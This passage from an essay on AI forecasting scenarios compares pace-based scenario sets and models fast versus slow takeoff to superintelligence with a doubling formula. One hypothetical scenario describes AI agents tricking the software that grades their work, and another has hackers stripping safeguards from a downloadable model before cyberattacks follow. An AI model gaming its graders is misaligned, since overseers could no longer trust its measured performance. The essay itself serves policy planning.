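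The pace label on the Plateau scenario only loosely determines what happens in it. Progress slows during 2026 because developers run short of high-quality data and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades their work. Investment also falls. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run that uses five times as much computation as was used to train any public model. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, share prices collapse and a mild "AI winter" follows. By 2029 AI is cheap, familiar and widely used.

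In the other ending, the gamble succeeds and the new system can work reliably for much longer. A rival releases a model of similar ability for anyone to download, hackers remove its safeguards by December 2027, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. Plateau therefore covers both a future where capability levels off and one where it jumps. Both stories end in 2029, so neither reaches AGI or what might come after it.

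OpenAI's prediction scores improved much faster after February 2026, whereas the Plateau storyline has progress flattening further by the end of that year. Although this evidence comes from one company, it makes the scenario look less likely than it did in July 2025.

### Two worlds with the same 2030

In two hypothetical worlds, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by mid-2030 and can do many professional jobs that would take a person a month. In 2031 it reaches AGI by a stricter definition, matching top experts at virtually everything. Superintelligence follows in 2032 in one world and in 2043 in the other.

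These worlds need not differ in any visible way before AGI arrives. If superintelligence is ten doublings of capability above AGI, the first doubling takes *d* months, and each later doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before, then:

months of takeoff = *d* × (1 − *b*¹⁰) ÷ (1 − *b*)

If the first doubling takes 3.7 months, takeoff lasts 12 months when *b* is 0.7, as in *AI 2027*, and about 143 months, or almost 12 years, when *b* is 1.28. The entire difference arises because each doubling is easier than the one before in the first case and harder in the second.

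Observers would have trouble telling the worlds apart even after AGI arrived. The first doubling would look the same in both. The second would take 2.6 months in the fast world, ending 6.3 months after AGI, and 4.7 months in the slow one, ending 8.4 months after AGI. By the time the evidence pointed to the fast world, takeoff there would be more than half over, with less than six months to go. Real measurements would be noisier, so the evidence would probably come later.

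| Scenario set | Where both worlds belong |
|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Progress Continues |
| Government Office for Science | The middle trajectory, in which progress has continued |
| Sarma and colleagues | The arrival dates of the scaling maximalist, who expects a compressed takeoff |

The OECD and British sets give both worlds the same label and leave the rest unspecified. The RAND table misleads in a different way. It lists a compressed takeoff beside the arrival date, which is correct for one world but wrong by eleven years for the other.

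The difference matters for plans made in 2030. If a government waits for AGI before setting up an inspectorate that needs three years to recruit and train its staff, the inspectorate opens in 2034, two years after superintelligence in the fast world and nine years before it in the slow one. To be ready for both worlds, the government would have to start hiring before AGI arrived. A scenario set that ends in 2030 gives it no reason to do so, because both worlds still look manageable in that year.

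Questions about a later year are more likely to distinguish the fast world from the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts repeatedly, asks about AI's effects as late as 2040. By then the fast world would have had superintelligence for eight years, while the slow world would still be three years away from it. Sarma and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

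A single judgement of AI's importance in 2040 combines when AGI arrives, how fast takeoff is and how quickly AI spreads through the economy. An expert who expects AGI in 2031 and slow adoption could give the same answer as one who expects AGI in 2038 and very fast adoption. A planner can learn from the median how large the effects might be, but not which of those futures the experts had in mind, and the two would require quite different preparations.

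### The case for a single scale

Scenario writers have good reasons to limit the number of variables. The Government Office for Science began its original set in 2023 with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Its team removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted to choose the final five. Adding a fast or slow takeoff would have doubled the combinations to 64, giving officials more to reject and leaving less room in the final five for differences over jobs, security or international cooperation.

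Adding takeoff speed would complicate a scenario set less than this suggests, because it matters only in scenarios where AI reaches human level. Progress Stalls and Progress Slows have no takeoff. The OECD could describe a fast and a slow continuation of Progress Accelerates and have only five main scenarios.

Another argument for stopping at 2030 is that nobody can say much about later years. The experts consulted by the OECD had little confidence that they could predict AI progress even to 2030. The Government Office for Science focuses on broad outcomes in that year because details about particular models would soon be out of date. A department deciding how to train teachers or buy software over the next three years may need nothing beyond those broad outcomes.

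Other fields use much longer horizons. The Centre for Future Generations drew on Shell's energy scenarios and on the socio-economic pathways used in climate research, which run to 2100. Such long projections are useful for population and energy systems because these change slowly, but AI may change too quickly for them. Still, 2030 is an awkward choice of end date because many forecasts put AGI within a few years of it. A scenario that ends just before AGI arrives gives no guidance on what to do when it does.

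People can also check pace scales against actual progress. In Progress Stalls, AI in mid-2030 completes four-hour software tasks about half the time. The Government Office for Science reports that METR's estimate had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month in which the OECD published its paper. The office warns that this figure comes from one kind of task and allows frequent failure, so it does not show that AI is equally independent elsewhere. Even so, software ability has passed the level in the slowest scenario more than four years early.

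A forecast of takeoff length offers no such early test, because its main claim concerns a period that has not begun. As the two-worlds example shows, even the first months of takeoff might not reveal how long it will last. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has systematically replicated Davidson's takeoff model or adversarially tested it. A government that published scenarios with precise takeoff lengths would risk giving a rough guess the authority of an official estimate.

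Leaving takeoff out, however, makes readers guess its speed themselves. Readers of the British scenarios will probably assume that progress continues after 2030 at whatever pace the scenario had reached, because the report offers nothing else. If AI starts to improve itself in 2031, that assumption could be badly wrong. Including both a one-year and a twelve-year takeoff as possibilities would be less precise but would more honestly reflect what people know.

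A single scale would lose little information if arrival time and takeoff speed were closely linked, because fast progress up to 2030 would then imply a fast takeoff. In the AI Futures Model they are only loosely linked. In about two-thirds of its simulations where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, doublings do not shorten as sharply as in *AI 2027*'s median case. In Davidson's model the link can even reverse, depending on which input is uncertain.

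The RAND review gives a reason to include the unlikely combinations anyway. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for, rather than argue over exact probabilities. Defence ministries prepare for a war over Taiwan on this basis, even if they think it improbable. An AGI that arrives in 2040 and becomes superintelligent within a year meets the same conditions. It is plausible on Kokotajlo's reasoning, and its consequences could be enormous. Few governments would be ready for it, because governments that expect AGI late are likely to expect a gradual climb too.
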